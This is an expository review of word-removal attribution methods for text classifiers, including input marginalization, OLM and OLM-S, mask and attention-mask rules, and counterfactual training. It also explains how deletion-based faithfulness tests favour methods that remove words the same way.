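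| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

With two classes, the log-odds scores cancel because the log odds of p and 1 − p differ only in sign. IM therefore satisfies class zero-sum on film reviews but generally not on SNLI, which has three classes. This fault is minor, since each log-odds score is still a valid comparison of one class with all the rest. The scores mislead only someone who compares them across classes, who might conclude that the word counted more strongly against B than for A, although A's probability rose by the same 0.3 that B's fell.

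### The conflict with completeness

Many attribution methods are designed to satisfy a different property, completeness. In the version that Harbecke and Alt take from Sebastian Bach and colleagues' 2015 work on images, the scores of all the words must add up to the model's output for the class. No method can satisfy both completeness and class zero-sum. In a table with a row for each word and a column for each class, completeness makes each column add up to that class's probability, so the whole table adds up to one. But class zero-sum requires the table to add up to zero, because every row must.

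The conflict depends on that version of completeness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, measure the output relative to a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image or an all-zero embedding. Their scores must add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. Summed over all classes, this difference is 1 − 1 = 0, which agrees with class zero-sum. They add that if the model's output for the baseline is close to zero, one can ignore the baseline and read the scores as shares of the output itself. But a classifier's probabilities for the baseline also add up to one, so they cannot be close to zero for every class.

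OLM doesn't satisfy this weaker version either. It compares each word with its own replacements while leaving the others in place, so the scores need not add up to a particular total. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 0.9 probability of being favourable, and an average of 0.1 when either word is replaced. Both words score 0.8, and the total of 1.6 is larger than any probability. Harbecke and Alt don't consider this a drawback, and cite Alicja Gosiewska and Przemyslaw Biecek, who argued in 2019 that forcing scores to add up to the output hides how features interact. The two words in "not bad" do interact, and any division of the 0.9 between them would be arbitrary. Still, one cannot read an OLM score as the share of the output that a word accounts for.

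### Three older axioms

Harbecke and Alt show that OLM meets three further axioms from earlier work. The first, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it because some methods that pass credit back through a network layer by layer can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. OLM uses only outputs, so its full average meets the axiom. When OLM samples replacement words, both networks must be scored with the same samples, or their scores will differ by chance.

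Linearity concerns models built by adding others together. If a model averages the outputs of two classifiers, its attributions should be the average of theirs. Suppose a word raises the first classifier's output from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the second's at 0.5. The OLM scores are 0.4 and 0. The combined classifier's output rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so its score is 0.2, the average that the axiom requires. IM's log odds violate the axiom because the separate scores, 3.17 and 0 bits, average 1.58, but the combined classifier's score is 1.22.

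The last axiom, Sensitivity-1, requires each feature's score to equal the change in output from removing that feature alone. It is a special case of a condition that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The general condition requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output from removing all n together. Sensitivity-1 is the case where n is one, and completeness relative to a baseline is the case where n is the total number of features. OLM defines each word's score as the change from removing that word, so it satisfies Sensitivity-1 automatically, as does every other method that removes one word at a time.

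None of these axioms restricts the infiller. The proofs work for any set of weights that adds up to one, including fixed-token replacement, which gives [UNK] a weight of one and every real word a weight of zero. Plain deletion also satisfies the axioms. They can count against log odds or methods that pass credit through the layers, but they give no reason to prefer OLM to its closest rivals. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* expresses a similar reservation about Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues derived from their axioms. Several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but each fixes the type of method in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions. OLM assumes that BERT's predictions are the right comparison, and that assumption is supported by the argument about out-of-distribution inputs.

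### How much a position could matter

Harbecke and Alt also propose a second score, OLM-S, with S for sensitivity. It is the standard deviation of the explained model's output over the same replacements:

s_c = √( Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · (f_c(x₋ᵢ, w) − m_c)² )

where m_c is the average output that OLM subtracts. The original word does not appear in the formula. The infiller predicts from the surrounding text, so every word that could stand in a gap gets the same OLM-S score there.

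In the constructed example of "The film was ___" with the candidates "great", "long" and "bad", the average output was 0.635. The OLM score is 0.315 if the author wrote "great", −0.135 for "long" and −0.585 for "bad". Weighted by the infiller's probabilities, these three scores average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is OLM-S. OLM-S is therefore the typical size of the OLM scores that the infiller's candidates would receive in that position.

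OLM-S helps when an OLM score of zero is ambiguous. Suppose a word gives an output of 0.5, and its two equally likely replacements give 0.9 and 0.1. The replacements average 0.5, so the word's OLM score is zero, even though the output depends on which word is in that position. OLM-S is 0.4. If the model ignored the position, both scores would be zero. Harbecke and Alt expect changes to single words to have little effect in longer texts, and suggest using OLM-S to check this. Because OLM-S is never negative, it cannot show which class a word favours.

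### "Forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending"

The paper's main example is the film review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." RoBERTa correctly classified it as unfavourable. Of the seven methods that Harbecke and Alt compare, only OLM and OLM-S give "forced" a high score. These are the words that BERT most often supplied in its place:

| Replacement for "forced" | Draws out of 100 | Probability of "unfavourable" |
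|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.074 |
| cold | 3 | 1 |
| beautiful | 2 | 0.00014 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| low | 2 | 1 |
| nice | 2 | 0.00083 |
| old | 2 | 1 |
| perfect | 2 | 0.00039 |
| quiet | 2 | 1 |
| real | 2 | 0.0065 |
| sweet | 2 | 0.00019 |
| wonderful | 2 | 0.00031 |
| yes | 2 | 1 |
| young | 2 | 0.99 |

Harbecke and Alt don't print the score of "forced", but it can be estimated from the table. The listed words cover 43 of the 100 draws, and their average output is 0.55. The original output must have been close to 1, since deleting one word in the review lowered it by 1 after rounding. The estimated score is therefore 1 minus 0.55, or about 0.45. Depending on the other 57 draws, the true score could be from 0.20 to 0.77. The highest OLM score in the review is 0.76, but it probably belongs to another word, because "forced" would reach it only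 if almost every unlisted replacement had made the review favourable.

The outputs are mostly close to 0 or 1. Their standard deviation over the listed draws is 0.48, just below the maximum of 0.5, and the highest OLM-S score in the review is 0.47. A single adjective at the start can determine the classification, even when "thoroughly condescending" remains. The classifier gave "Wonderful, familiar and thoroughly condescending" only a 0.0003 probability of being unfavourable. Harbecke and Alt note that no other method in their comparison captures this.

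It is less clear that the classifier's output should be attributed to "forced". When the word is deleted, "condescending" remains and the output hardly changes. When "wonderful" replaces it, the new word overrides "condescending", so much of the OLM score comes from the effect of adding praise. The two results are compatible because deletion tests whether the classifier can produce the same output without the word, while OLM compares the word with other ways to open the review.

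The example also shows how the infiller affects the score. BERT's top replacement was "familiar", which repeats the next word of the review and produces a sentence few critics would write. The classifier labelled this version unfavourable with complete confidence, so the nine draws of "familiar" raised the average and lowered the score of "forced". Without them, the estimate from the listed words would be 0.57 instead of 0.45.

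### Low correlations with other methods

Harbecke and Alt then compared OLM with other methods on three tasks. In MNLI, as in SNLI, the classifier must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, but the sentences come from many kinds of writing. SST-2 consists of film reviews. CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, contains about 10,000 sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. The classifiers were much stronger than those of Kim and colleagues, with accuracies of 90.2 per cent on MNLI and 94.5 per cent on SST-2. On CoLA, the classifier reached a Matthews correlation of 61.3, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

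Besides deletion and [UNK], the comparison includes three gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in a word's embedding. Sensitivity Analysis takes the absolute value of the gradient, Gradient*Input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the real input. Harbecke and Alt object to all three because text is discrete. A slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the gradient describes the model's behaviour on inputs that cannot occur.

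For each sentence, they computed the correlation between OLM's scores for the correct label and those of the other method, then averaged over the development set (the data held back for checking a model):

| Average correlation with OLM | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| [UNK] | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity Analysis | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
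| Gradient*Input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

They compared OLM-S only with Sensitivity Analysis, the other score that is never negative, and found correlations of 0.35, 0.37 and 0.29. OLM agrees most with the two other methods that remove words, but only moderately. So the choice of replacement changes the explanations considerably, and deleting words to save computation does not approximate OLM well.

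The correlations cannot show which method is better. Adding random numbers to the deletion scores would make them worse, and it would also lower their correlation with the original scores. Harbecke and Alt partly accept this, calling the gradient methods "merely a comparison and not a gold standard" and saying that no general evaluation of explanation methods exists. But they also argue that OLM adds value by producing distinctive results, and that its low correlation with gradient methods suggests that ignoring the discreteness of language is a problem. A flaw in OLM could produce the same correlations.

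OLM and deletion have a correlation of 0.60 on MNLI, but even two OLM runs with different random draws would not match perfectly, and runs with different infillers would probably differ more. The paper reports neither comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from removing words differently. Pham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.72 between IM and its ten-candidate version, although both used BERT to fill in the removed words, which makes 0.60 look less like a sharp disagreement.

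### When the infiller corrects the error

CoLA has the lowest correlation with deletion and [UNK], and it poses a special difficulty for OLM because the language model tends to repair the errors that the classifier is meant to detect. One of CoLA's unacceptable sentences is "many evidence was provided." When "many" is hidden, a language model trained on correct English is likely to suggest "more", "no" or "further", all of which remove the mistake.

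Harbecke and Alt report only correlations for CoLA, so one can only infer from OLM's formula how such repairs affect the scores. An error often has more than one possible correction, so several words may score high. In "The cats sleeps", for example, changing either "cats" to "cat" or "sleeps" to "slept" would fix the agreement.

Repairs can be useful for explaining an unacceptable sentence, since the words with high scores are those whose replacement removes the error. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later found that filling gaps with a large language model matched human annotations on CoLA better than deletion did, though they tested only unacceptable sentences. Acceptable sentences are harder to explain this way. In "They can sing.", likely replacements such as "help" or "swim" leave the sentence just as correct, so "sing" should score close to zero, as should the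 other words. The attribution would then barely explain why the classifier accepted the sentence.

This may also explain the low correlations on CoLA, although Harbecke and Alt did not test that. Most sentences in the corpus are acceptable. If all the OLM scores in a sentence are close to zero, the differences between them are largely sampling noise, so they would correlate only weakly with other scores. Deletion, by contrast, often makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable, which gives high scores to the words the sentence needs.

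The usual objection to deletion is also weaker here, because a CoLA classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples of broken grammar, while a sentiment classifier's training data may contain none. The CoLA classifier was trained to judge strings like "They sing can" or "Can sing". For this task, grammatical replacements may hide the property that the classifier responds to.

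## Comparing marginalization with mask tokens and other ways of removing a word

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Harbecke and Alt compared marginalization with the mask token, although the token needs only one run of the classifier per word instead of hundreds. *Search Methods for Sufficient, Socially-Aligned Feature Importance Explanations with In-Distribution Counterfactuals* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared marginalization with the mask token and three other removal rules on the same classifiers, and marginalization came last. This is an earlier version of their paper on out-of-distribution inputs.

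### Five removal rules on the same classifiers

Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs (SNLI), using 10,000 training examples per task. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained ten classifiers with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, such as some of the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then randomly removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens from validation texts and measured how often the classifiers still gave the correct label.

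Accuracy is a proxy here for how familiar the altered text is to the model. Each rule removes the same share of tokens, so if accuracy drops more under one rule, the extra drop should come from how that rule alters the text.

Four of the rules were deletion, the mask token, the zero vector and the attention mask. For marginalization, Hase and colleagues masked all the removed tokens and filled the gaps one at a time, in random order, with words sampled from BERT (or RoBERTa, for RoBERTa classifiers). They did this ten times per text and combined the outputs.

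| Removal rule | Accuracy with 50 or 80 per cent of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | One of the two best rules |
| Mask token | One of the two best rules |
| Deletion | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
| Marginalization | Lowest overall, in a few cases more than 10 points below the best rule |

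With BERT, the better of the top two rules beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. With RoBERTa, the margins reached 5.48 and 4.72 points. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the attention mask or the mask token for ordinarily trained classifiers, and suggest trying both.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) average every result over deletion, the attention mask and the mask token, but do not include marginalization. They credit the attention mask to Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith (2019). Averaging makes a result depend less on any one removal method, but it also hides any disagreement between the methods.

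### Why marginalization may have come last

Hase and colleagues did not test marginalization under the same conditions as the other four rules. For those four, they removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. They used only one set per text for marginalization because it is more than ten times slower.

This kind of vote draws on much more of the text than marginalization, which had to work from a single fifth of it. With 80 per cent of the tokens removed, each of the ten copies keeps a different fifth, so a given token has an 89 per cent chance of appearing in at least one copy (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Voting also cancels out errors. If the classifier were right 70 per cent of the time on each copy of a film review, independently of the other copies, a vote of ten would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent,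 so the true gain must be smaller, but voting alone could explain a large part of a 10-point gap.

The proportion of tokens hidden also puts the infiller at a disadvantage. BERT trained with 15 per cent of tokens hidden, but the significance tests in this comparison cover 50 and 80 per cent. At those levels, the infiller has very little context for the first gaps it fills, and its later guesses depend on the early ones. IM and OLM usually remove one word at a time, a case that Pham and colleagues later measured.

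The averaging may also be flawed. The printed formula samples each filled-in text from the infiller and then multiplies the classifier's output by the text's probability. Likely texts already turn up more often in the sample, so this counts their probability twice. With ten gaps, a text whose fillers are each twice as likely as another's is about a thousand times as likely overall, and it would dominate the average. The formula may just be loose notation that doesn't match the code. But if the code did weight samples this way, that would help explain why ten samples gave slightly better accuracy than 25, 50 or 100, a result that Hase and colleagues found surprising.

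Accuracy would be a problematic measure even in a fair comparison. Suppose the infiller turns "The film was great" into "The film was dull" and the classifier answers "unfavourable". The answer is right for this ordinary English sentence, but it counts as an error because the original review was favourable. Unlike a mask token, a sampled word can add evidence for the wrong class, and ten samples may not balance it out. So the low accuracy of marginalization does not show that its texts were unfamiliar to the classifier.

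### What the random seed contributes

The argument against unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't depend on that ranking, is that they may make part of an attribution reflect the model's starting weights and random seed instead of what it learned. Hase and colleagues call such attributions socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

They illustrate this with Gaussian processes, statistical models that fit curves to data. Before fitting one, the user chooses a prior, which includes an average value and a rule for how quickly the curve may change. The observations determine the curve near the data, but the prior determines it farther away. If an attribution compares the real input with one far from the data, changing the prior changes the score, even though the data are the same.

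A neural network's starting weights, training settings and order of examples have an effect comparable to the prior's. There is a hint of this in the comparison of removal rules. For RoBERTa on SST-2 with 80 per cent of the tokens removed, the attention mask beat the mask token by 3.06 points on average but did better for only six of the ten seeds, so classifiers trained on the same data reacted differently to the same way of removing tokens.

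This evidence is indirect, since Hase and colleagues compared accuracy across seeds, not attributions. A stronger test would explain all ten classifiers' predictions on the same sentences and check whether the attribution scores vary more with the mask token than with natural replacements. Marginalization would have its own bias in such a test. Hase and colleagues cite Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that averaging over a generative model's replacements brings that model's biases into the evaluation.

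### Training classifiers on texts with gaps

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, which makes the altered texts familiar to the model. Each training batch contains two copies of every text, one intact and one with between 50 and 95 per cent of its tokens removed at random. Both copies keep the original label.

They tried this with BERT on SNLI, again with ten seeds, for every rule except marginalization. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the rules nearly disappeared. The only significant difference they report is 2.23 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80 per cent of the tokens removed. On intact texts, the classifiers lost 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

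Marginalization was left out because it would have taken too much compute, with the infiller filling the gaps in every altered training text several times. It is therefore unclear whether marginalization did worse only because the classifier was unfamiliar with filled-in texts, or whether the sampled words also misled it. Training on filled-in texts should have brought marginalization level with the other methods in the first case, but left some of its deficit in the second.

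A classifier trained on masked text may not need an infiller. Suppose 100 training reviews become identical once a word is masked, and 60 of them are favourable. The usual training loss is then lowest when the classifier gives that masked text a 0.6 probability of being favourable, so the classifier learns the average label over the reviewers' own completions. Covert and colleagues describe the general case, in which a model trained with randomly missing features approximates the probability of the label given the features that remain. IM estimates a similar quantity from BERT's word probabilities and the classifier's own outputs. Counterfactual training uses the completions in the training data instead, so the infiller's bias toward encyclopedic English no longer matters.

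Removing tokens at random takes little compute and avoids leaking information about the label. Covert and colleagues note that such leaks can happen when a model selects which features to keep while it is still learning. Hase and colleagues briefly tried using real explanations to choose which tokens to remove, but this took a lot of compute, the explanations kept changing as the classifier learned, and the resulting models seemed less robust.

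This remedy requires retraining the classifier, so one explains a different model, which can behave differently from the original. On the BoolQ dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the original classifier's confidence by 52 points, but the retrained one's by only 36. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the drops were 34 and 22 points. Hase and colleagues argue that the original model's larger drops are no reason to prefer it as easier to explain, since they come partly from its reaction to unfamiliar text. Training on text with missing words may also have taught the retrained model to classify from fewer words, in which case its smaller drops reflect a real change in how it classifies.

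Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed the idea further with RoBERTa. They masked tokens in half of the texts in each training batch, at a rate drawn between 0 and 100 per cent for each text, and left the other half intact. This did not reduce accuracy across 16 datasets, although training took roughly twice as long.

They also found a cleaner check than accuracy on partly masked text. If every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always answers with the most common class. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Since there were no words left to recover the answer from, the natural explanation is that the classifiers were unfamiliar with the input. The mask token is therefore not automatically safe for a classifier built on a masked language model.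 Fine-tuning can weaken what the model learned about the token, and the model learned it from text with only a small share of words masked.

On classifiers trained with masking, leave-one-out scores computed with the mask token did very well in a deletion test. Their margin over random masking on SST-2 was 51.6 points, compared with 31.8 for Integrated Gradients. But the test also masks tokens, so it favours masking-based scores, much as the BERT-based replacement curve favours IM. Madsen and colleagues did not run the test on classifiers without masked training because they considered that the result would be invalid.

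### Models that write from left to right

The advice to use the mask token or the attention mask comes from experiments on BERT and RoBERTa. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested similar rules on Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google that predicts each word from the words before it. They used a version fine-tuned for the classification task and the standard version trained to follow instructions.

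They measured how improbable each altered text was under the model, rather than accuracy. They set a threshold that only 1 per cent of the original film reviews exceeded and counted the altered reviews above it. They used three attribution methods to choose which tokens to remove and varied the share removed from 10 to 50 per cent, so the results below are ranges.

| Altered reviews above the threshold (per cent) | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-following Gemma |
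|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Attention mask | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Words from a trained editor | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

By this measure, nearly every text with mask tokens was out of distribution for the instruction-following model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that mask replacement avoids such artefacts in large language models, although that paper uses a mask token chosen for each model.

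The near-zero figures for the fine-tuned version are weak evidence that it handles the gaps well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain the figures by noting that fine-tuning on one task makes a model less sensitive to odd language. But the same model supplies the probabilities used to detect odd language, so the figures may be near zero only because fine-tuning has made it a poor detector.

The editors are language models trained to fill gaps so that the text fits a given label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh give them a label other than the one predicted by the model being explained. The resulting text is natural, but the editor fills the gaps with words that favor the other label instead of just removing the original words' influence. This suits Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's purpose of testing attributions, but it would not give a neutral baseline for computing them.

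### Recovering the cancelled word

A rule can also fail by removing too little. Suzuki, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *言語モデルに対するトークンのキャンセルアウト手法の比較* (a comparison of methods for cancelling tokens in language models), object that the accuracy test of Hase and colleagues ignores this. If a model can work out from the context that the missing word was "good", it will classify the text correctly, and the rule will score better on the test even though it has not cancelled the word's effect.

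They compared the zero vector, the mask token, the attention mask and two kinds of marginalization. Weighted marginalization is input marginalization (IM) restricted to the most likely candidates. Uniform marginalization, their own proposal, uses the same candidates but weights them equally. The uniform infiller that Kim and colleagues tried used the whole vocabulary.

In the first experiment, Suzuki and colleagues removed 9,000 tokens from SST-2 and 5,000 from a collection of short biographies, one at a time. They gave each result to a masked language model and measured the probability it assigned to the original token. Both marginalization methods used ten candidates.

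The mask token and weighted marginalization gave similar results, with many tokens almost fully recovered and many others not recovered at all. To see why, suppose the model gives the original word a probability of 0.9 when it is masked and predicts any word actually present with near certainty. Weighted marginalization gives the original a weight of 0.9, so the recovered probability is also about 0.9. Under uniform marginalization, the original is one of ten equally weighted candidates, so the probability falls to about 0.1. Uniform marginalization hid the original best, followed by the zero vector.

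The attention mask barely hid the removed word, but this result may be misleading. The mask stops other positions from using the word but leaves the word's own embedding in place. The language model makes its prediction at that same position, so it can recover the word from the embedding. A BERT classifier takes its output from a special token at the start of the text, which has no access to the blocked word.

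### Gender in occupation biographies

The second experiment did involve a classifier. Each biography is labelled with one of 27 occupations. In the training data, the proportion of women ranges from 10 per cent among rappers to 91 per cent among nurses, so BERT can learn to use gender as a clue to occupation. Suzuki and colleagues cancelled names and gendered pronouns during fine-tuning to see whether this prevented BERT from doing so.

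For each occupation, they took the share of women the classifier correctly identified and subtracted the share for men. They correlated this gap with the proportion of women in the occupation. A high correlation means the classifier does better on women in mostly female occupations and on men in mostly male ones.

| Rule used in training | Correlation (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.838 | 0.861 |
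| Zero vector | 0.804 | 0.862 |
| Attention mask | 0.796 | 0.863 |
| Mask token | 0.701 | 0.837 |
| Uniform marginalization | 0.517 | 0.805 |

Uniform marginalization reduced both the correlation and the accuracy the most. Suzuki and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as a sign of success, because gender helps predict occupation in these data. The correlation did not reach zero, probably because words such as "mother" and "husband" remained.

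For each biography, the infiller supplied its two most likely words for the first gap and then completed the rest to match. In most cases this produced one version with "she" and one with "he", and training used the average of the two predictions. Averaging balanced gender because the top two candidates happened to be opposites, but the ten likeliest words for a gap in a film review need not balance out. The test did not include weighted marginalization because that method had behaved so much like the mask token in the first test.

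The reported p-values, from 0.0058 down to about 0.00000005, are for tests of whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether the rules differ from each other. With only 27 occupations, the gap between 0.701 and 0.517 is about one standard error if we treat the two correlations as independent. They come from the same occupations, so a paired test could be more decisive, but the lead over the mask token is uncertain.

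The zero vector also gave different results in the two experiments. It was second-best at hiding a word from the language model, but it left the gender correlation almost unchanged. Suzuki and colleagues do not explain this, or say whether they also cancelled the names and pronouns in the test biographies. A word that a language model cannot recover may still affect a classifier, or the two tests may measure different things.

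### Natural text or complete removal

A good removal rule should give the classifier text it can handle and take away what the word contributed. These aims conflict when the context makes the missing word easy to predict. In "in ___ of a large crowd", the most likely filler is "front", which makes the text natural but restores the removed word, so input marginalization (IM) gives "front" a low attribution score.

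The mask token has a milder form of the same problem. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) recommends [UNK] instead, on the grounds that a model trained to replace [MASK] with fitting words will produce scores that are too low. In its example, deleting "is" from a sentence raised the attention between two other words (the weight one gives the other) from 0.07 to 0.12, while replacing "is" with [UNK] raised the attention only to 0.08. This supports [UNK] over deletion but does not test whether [MASK] lowers the scores.

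High accuracy after removal is therefore ambiguous. The classifier may have handled a familiar kind of gap, inferred the missing word, or found enough evidence in the other words without inferring anything. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since it can result from strange input, thorough removal or a filler that points to the wrong class. The good results for the mask token in the first comparison and the high recovery in the Japanese study could have the same cause, because BERT's training in filling masks helps with both.

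Part of the disagreement is about what removal means. Covert and colleagues require only that the result not depend on the removed word. The mask token meets this condition even if BERT can guess the word, because the guess comes entirely from the context. Suzuki and colleagues also require that the model be unable to tell what the word was. Changing a single position cannot erase the clues in the neighbouring words. Uniform marginalization instead outweighs those clues by giving every candidate word equal weight, but this discards the probabilities that justified IM's formula.

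Weighting all candidates equally can raise a word's score sharply. The comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." scored 0.07 bits under IM and 2.5 under the padding rule. If the comma, "a" and "not" each had a weight of one third, the average output would fall from 0.978 to 0.804 and the comma would score 3.5 bits. With ten equally weighted candidates, nine of them leaving the output at 0.978, it would still score 1.9 bits. The comma can get a high score even when all the filled-in texts are good English, because a word that reverses the meaning counts as much as the comma itself.

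## Testing marginalization against plain deletion

Scoring one word by marginalization can take hundreds of runs of the classifier, whereas leave-one-out deletion takes one. Kim and colleagues never compared the two methods, but Pham and colleagues did in the study that reproduced the replacement curve (published in 2021, revised in 2022). Setting aside two tests they considered biased, they found no evidence that marginalization was better than deletion.

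They fine-tuned BERT classifiers for three tasks. The first again used film reviews from SST-2. The second used e-SNLI, which consists of the SNLI sentence pairs plus human highlights of the words that justify each label. Its examples average 24 tokens. In the third, MultiRC, the classifier reads a passage, a question and a proposed answer, about 299 tokens in all, and decides whether the answer is correct. Accuracy was 92.7 per cent on SST-2, 90.9 on e-SNLI and 69.1 on MultiRC.

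For IM, they averaged over only BERT's ten most likely words. These covered 90 per cent of BERT's probability on e-SNLI and 92 per cent on MultiRC, but less on SST-2. They converted the deletion scores to log odds as well, so the methods differed only in how they removed a word.

### How the test decided the winner

Pham and colleagues ran two versions of the deletion test, both stopping at 20 per cent of the words. One deletes the words and the other replaces each with the word BERT predicts is most likely.

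| Area under the curve (lower is better) | IM | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, test replaces words | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, test replaces words | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |

IM ranked first in every test that replaced words with BERT's predictions and last in both tests that deleted words, where plain deletion ranked first. The ten-word shortcut does not explain IM's poor result on SST-2, because the original version of IM did slightly worse on the same test, at 0.4783.

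The same methods won when the test was repeated on SST-2 with RoBERTa in place of BERT. Pham and colleagues describe this as a change of infiller, but something else must have changed too, most likely the classifier, because the area for deletion under the deleting test rose from 0.4241 to 0.4416, and that figure doesn't involve an infiller.

The first step of the test shows most clearly why the reversal happens. Deletion gives its highest score to the word whose removal lowers the output most, so when the test deletes one word, no other ranking can produce a lower first point on the curve. IM has the same advantage when the test samples a replacement from BERT, because the expected output after the replacement is the average that IM subtracts.

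Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being favourable, and consider two of its words (the numbers are invented):

| | Output after deletion | Average output over BERT's words |
|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Word B | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Deletion ranks A first and IM ranks B first. If the test deletes the top word, deletion scores 0.60 and IM scores 0.70, where lower is better. IM does better if the test samples replacements instead, with an average of 0.65 against 0.80 for deletion. We can't determine from either result which word the classifier relied on.

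The guarantee covers only the first word removed. A 20-token review loses four tokens, and after the first, the remaining words may interact in ways that single-word scores miss. The guarantee is also weaker for IM in this study because the test uses only BERT's most likely word. Still, a method that matches the test exactly on the first word has a large advantage when the test removes so few.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, found the same bias independently. They point out that a deletion test limited to one word is simply leave-one-out deletion under another name, so it measures how closely two attribution methods agree. To show what follows, they scored SST-2 reviews by deletion, by IM and by HEDGE, a method that scores a span of words by padding out the rest of the sentence. They then varied the removal rule in the test:

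| Test on SST-2 | Deletion | IM | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top words: average fall in output (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete top words: area under the curve (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace top words using BERT: average fall in output (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace top words using BERT: area under the curve (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
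| Pad the least important words: area under the curve (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Any of the three methods can come first. The last row is the most neutral comparison here of deletion and IM, because neither method uses padding. Deletion is slightly ahead, by 0.022, but padding the least important words tests something different from removing the most important ones.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that the problem arises even in linear models, so it does not require the complexity of a neural network. For example, if a model outputs 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero changes the output by 3 and setting b to zero changes it by 5, so b looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so a looks more important. The best attribution method for the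 first test multiplies each weight by its input, and the best for the second uses the weights alone. In experiments on an image classifier, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods also depended heavily on the replacement rule. Filling the gaps with a generative model, the image counterpart of marginalization, did not resolve the conflict between removing information and keeping the image realistic.

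### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The bias also affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two scores that *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adopted for a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the highlighted words, and it should be high because deleting the right words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, and it should be low because the right words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. For methods that score every word, *ERASER* averages the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

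If the highlight is a single word, comprehensiveness equals that word's deletion score, so again no method can beat deletion. Sufficiency is less closely tied to deletion scores because it is computed by deleting everything except the top words. Pham and colleagues say the bias applies to both scores in principle, but they did not measure it.

The benchmark's own results are consistent with this. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME, and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On e-SNLI it reached 0.437, compared with 0.180 for gradients and 0.081 for random scores. Of the three methods, only LIME computes its scores by removing words. It may be the most faithful, but a test that also removes words cannot show whether it is. DeYoung and colleagues presented the scores as a starting point and called how to measure faithfulness an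 open question.

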